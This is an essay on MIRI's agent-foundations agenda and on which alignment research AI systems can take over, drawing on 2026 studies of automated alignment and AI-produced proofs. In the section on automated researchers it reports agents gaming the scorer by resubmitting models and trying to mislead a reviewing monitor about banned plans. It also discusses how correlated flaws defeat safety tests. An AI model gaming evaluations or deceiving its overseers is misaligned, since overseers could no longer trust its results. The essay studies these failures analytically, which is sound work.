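Earlier neglectedness arguments concerned mainstream machine learning, but in 2022 Soares made one about the AI safety field itself. He expected an AI's abilities to spread suddenly to many new areas while its alignment failed to follow, an event he calls the "sharp left turn". He reviewed about a dozen of the field's plans and concluded that most either missed this problem or assumed it away. A plan to train truthful AI, for example, does not explain how the AI would stay truthful after the turn. He thought the problem was only "normally hard" and that very few people were trying to solve it.

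John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in a postmortem of the field in December 2024. He compared researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that newcomers find the hard problems intractable and move to easier ones on which they can show progress. He wanted recruits with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc. If he is right, the incentives that MIRI blamed for academic neglect had reappeared among people who cared about the risk.

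Researchers may also leave a topic because they have learned something, which is a problem for both diagnoses. Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed utility indifference, told Soares that after many years he no longer expected the key insights to come from philosophy or mathematics. He thought these had been useful but had, perhaps temporarily, "run their course". His company had built a test in which a classifier learns from pictures of faces whose expressions always match a printed word. It then receives a picture of a smiling face with the word "SAD", and should detect that its training fits two rules and request clarification about which one people meant.

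Soares said that asking for labels in such cases was a shallow idea, worth implementing but with little bearing on the hard problem. Yet the idea closely resembles ambiguity identification, which he and Fallenstein had put on their agenda in 2014. So he and Armstrong disagreed more about whether solving a small version of the problem teaches anything about the large one than about the topic. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought the two versions were as different as building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

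Critics of theory-first work object that it gets too little feedback. Proofs expose mathematical errors, as when Fallenstein found that Armstrong's agent could be blackmailed, but they don't show when a correct theorem is irrelevant. Soares said his view did not predict much more evidence before the sharp left turn than people already had. Results from today's models therefore can't refute his view, which leaves him few ways to discover that he is wrong.

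Kosoy defends theory but shares part of this criticism. She thinks MIRI made important progress but engaged too little with learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. She wants mathematical work alongside experiments that test theorists' hypotheses. She also thinks MIRI's departure did damage, because many people took it as proof that the whole approach was doomed.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone tried. Soares estimated that three to six people were working on directions like Garrabrant's and Kosoy's. If five people would need a century, the work takes 500 person-years. Fifty people could finish it in ten years if it could be divided perfectly among them. It probably can't, but Soares also hoped that one of the fifty would make a discovery that unlocked the rest of the work.

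He did not expect Wentworth's research program to succeed, but said that a hundred such programs, if largely uncorrelated, might put the odds in humanity's favor. If each independently has a 2% chance of success, three have a 6% chance of at least one success, and a hundred have an 87% chance. If there is instead a 50% chance that a shared assumption makes them all fail, and each has a 4% chance otherwise, the chance for a hundred falls to 49%. MIRI's topics all assumed that a theory of idealized reasoners would help with real ones, so they were a less diverse portfolio than their number suggests.

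The sooner applications of the theory should have been expected, the more their absence counts against it. Someone in 2014 might have given the theory a 10% chance of being useful. If a useful theory had only a 30% chance of producing a visible application by now, the lack of one lowers that estimate to about 7%. If the chance was 80%, the estimate falls to about 2%. Although MIRI's own leaders stopped waiting for applications, the 30% assumption is easier to defend because so few people were working on the theory.

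## Which alignment research can be left to AI systems

The fourth criterion in MIRI's 2014 agenda added later AI systems to the division of labor. In 2014 nobody could test which problems people could safely leave to them. By late 2026 AI systems were retraining other models to behave better and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so part of the criterion can now be compared with results.

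### The 2013 dispute over better tools

In the 2013 strategy debate, Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems of Friendly AI, but he thought they should wait. He expected progress in AI to give them better tools, and he wanted to work in a future laboratory where researchers could "poke your AI" instead of relying on pure theory.

In the debate summary that MIRI published, Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast for anyone to have time to use the better tools. He also doubted that people could build systems that were both safe and extremely helpful with these problems.

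In the full transcript from MIRI, Yudkowsky made an exception for any part of a system that produces proofs. He did not care where the proofs came from, as long as the source was not a hostile superintelligence that could break out of its confinement. Steinhardt called this an extreme case and thought people could also use a system whose output fell short of proof, if they did not accept that output blindly.

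Soares and Fallenstein also wrote that early smarter-than-human systems could design later ones if people could trust the research enough, and that theorists should focus on what a minimal reliable system would need. So the dispute was largely about which kinds of research people would be able to check.

### Experiments with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of fixing small language models. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks already measure:

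- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
- obeying a disguised harmful request (a jailbreak)
- following instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- seeking unnecessary power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the work went as follows.

1. Four agents surveyed the research literature.
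2. Five other agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.
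5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 60% to 70% has closed 25% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero.

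For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas, and submitted 30 that covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, not counting the processors, while a human idea cost up to $1,200.

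However, the people had only one attempt and could not revise their methods after seeing results. The agents' best method was also the best of about 150, which favors the agents even if all the methods are equally good. If chance typically moves a score by 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about 5 points better than it is, and the best of four only about 2. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labor rather than as a direct comparison. In this division, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

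Human ideas did not help either. The agents did about as well in thirty runs that started from a person's idea as in thirty where they chose their own direction.

This bears on the agenda's claim that people must understand a task before they delegate it. The researchers could measure deception, and the agents reduced it without their advice. For failures like deception, a good measurement can replace much of the theoretical understanding that Soares and Fallenstein wanted. The measurement must be good, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalize.

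The agenda's warning about deceptive assistants also proved relevant. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of these methods became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 was also the model that confirmed the suspected cases, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that it recognized in copies of itself. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

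They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised that version's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. In 2013, Steinhardt predicted that AI systems below human level would not have a huge impact on the development of later ones. This result is evidence against his prediction, although the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet was trying to fix.

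### Research without a score

AI agents did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to extra processors to write its own paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers.

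The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original researchers, but dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

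The agents also asked other AI systems for reviews, and those systems identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both this study and Chen's, so the contrast probably has more to do with the task than the model. Chen's agents received a score that showed whether each idea had worked, while Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question.

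*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that much of alignment research is of this harder kind. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

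Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release. Researchers can't release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they have to judge how much each of several indirect tests shows and then combine the results. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only 0.03% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that one shared flaw makes every test fail, all five will miss it about 5% of the time. AI systems doing this research are especially likely to share flaws if they had the same training.

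This can go wrong even if the AI researchers are not trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI researchers may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so their warning is mostly a forecast about harder work.

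### Proofs that few people understand

Mathematics should be the best case for delegation, since people can check a proof without trusting its source. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on ten long-standing open problems.

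On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, too many for the same treatment. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts concern 372 of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about eleven times more, which is still cheap compared with years of a mathematician's time.

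About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Human readers have to check the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that have no Lean version.

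Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

The Lean proof can also differ from the one that people read. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the solution's Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found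 two different proofs. Such a mismatch would matter for a safety proof, because engineers who studied the paper would learn an argument that no machine had checked.

People checked the statements of later results better but understood little of the proofs. In November, five physicists confirmed that an OpenAI proof addressed half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory central to particle physics is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

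On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with Claude. The formal version has about 17 million lines. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organizations behind Lean and its shared library of mathematics certified the statement and the proof the next day, though no person yet fully understands the argument. They could check the statement so quickly because the library already contained an accepted version of it.

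Little of this concerns alignment directly. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from the October release, and none of their titles mentions alignment or idealized agents. Some are in complexity theory, one of the fields from which the UK institute's Alignment Project invited proposals, so AI systems can probably prove theorems that alignment theorists would use, though it is less clear that they can supply the concepts. Scientific American reported that the key step in an earlier result from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and alignment theory has fewer finished ideas to combine. But AI systems' reliance on existing ideas may be temporary, because Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes many of the November results as coming from a new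 common framework.

### What is left for people to do

One of the October manuscripts is a 199-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement of this result is nine lines long. Anyone who trusts Lean can read those nine lines instead of the 199 pages.

In alignment, writing the nine lines would be the difficult part. Suppose someone asks for a proof that a system never deceives its operators, and formalizes this as "the system never asserts a sentence that contradicts its database". A system that leaves out every inconvenient fact satisfies the theorem, so Lean would accept the proof even though the operators would still be misled. Armstrong's utility-indifferent agent, whose weakness was blackmail, had a similar flaw. The agenda's claim that people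 need to understand a task before delegating it is correct here, because alignment researchers have no agreed definition of deception like the one mathematicians have long had for the zeta function.

Automating proofs therefore changes which part of theoretical work limits output. Suppose a result takes ten weeks: one to state the question, seven to prove the theorem and two to judge whether it means what people wanted. If a machine does the proof instantly, the result takes three weeks, and a theorist can produce more than three times as many. Further improvements in proof speed would then add nothing, but halving the time spent on judgment would raise output to five times the original.

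AI systems can now do much of the work Soares wanted from academics in 2015, exploring problems that MIRI had formalized. Yudkowsky's effort to make problems precise enough for outsiders to work on now looks more useful, because AI systems can work on them too. But if a theorist spent years on a proof in 2014 that an AI system could have found in 2026, the effort only made the result available twelve years sooner, which was valuable if someone needed it in the meantime.

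The opportunity costs in the example of the academic and the safety researcher change too. If anyone can run another agent for $4 an hour, giving it robustness work takes almost nothing away from theory. People should then do the tasks that AI systems do poorly, or those where nobody can tell good AI output from bad.

The same change affects neglectedness. Hendrycks gave honesty and power-averseness his highest rating for neglectedness, and both resemble failures that Chen's agents worked on. Once someone has built good benchmarks for a problem, agents can make it much less neglected without any new researchers joining the field. People may therefore use their time better by building the benchmarks than by working on the problem directly.

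AI systems may also take over posing the questions, though. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions in the October release, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this.

### Two views of what to automate

One view is that people should concentrate on conceptual work, because its results are hard to verify and AI systems will do it badly or misleadingly. Kirgis's rejected papers and the argument of Bowkis and colleagues support this view. The opposing view is that theory suits automation better than most alignment research, because a machine can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it. Yudkowsky's 2013 exception for proofs and the mathematical results of 2026 support that view.

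Both sides would leave proofs to AI systems. They disagree about how much of alignment theory consists of proofs, and about whether AI systems can also do the rest. Agent foundations includes both proofs and other work. For example, the construction of a logical inductor was a proof, but someone first had to decide that resistance to exploitation by efficient traders was a good criterion for a reasoner.

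Kirgis's method could help settle the question. Researchers could give an AI system an informal problem for which a theory group has found a good definition but not yet published it. Other theorists would compare the two definitions without knowing which one the AI wrote. If they often preferred the AI's definition, there would be less reason to reserve conceptual work for people.

Researchers could also test the human checkers by altering some formal statements of safety properties so that they remain provable but no longer capture the intended meaning. If experts noticed nearly all the changes, it would be reasonable to automate much more theory, but if they missed many, large numbers of correct proofs could make people confident in unsafe systems.

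One defense of agent foundations is that it has had few applications because hardly anyone worked on it. AI systems that produce proofs with little human effort could also test this defense by attempting the problems that theorists have already stated precisely. If the systems solved most of these problems and engineers still found no use for the results, a shortage of theorists would no longer be a good explanation.
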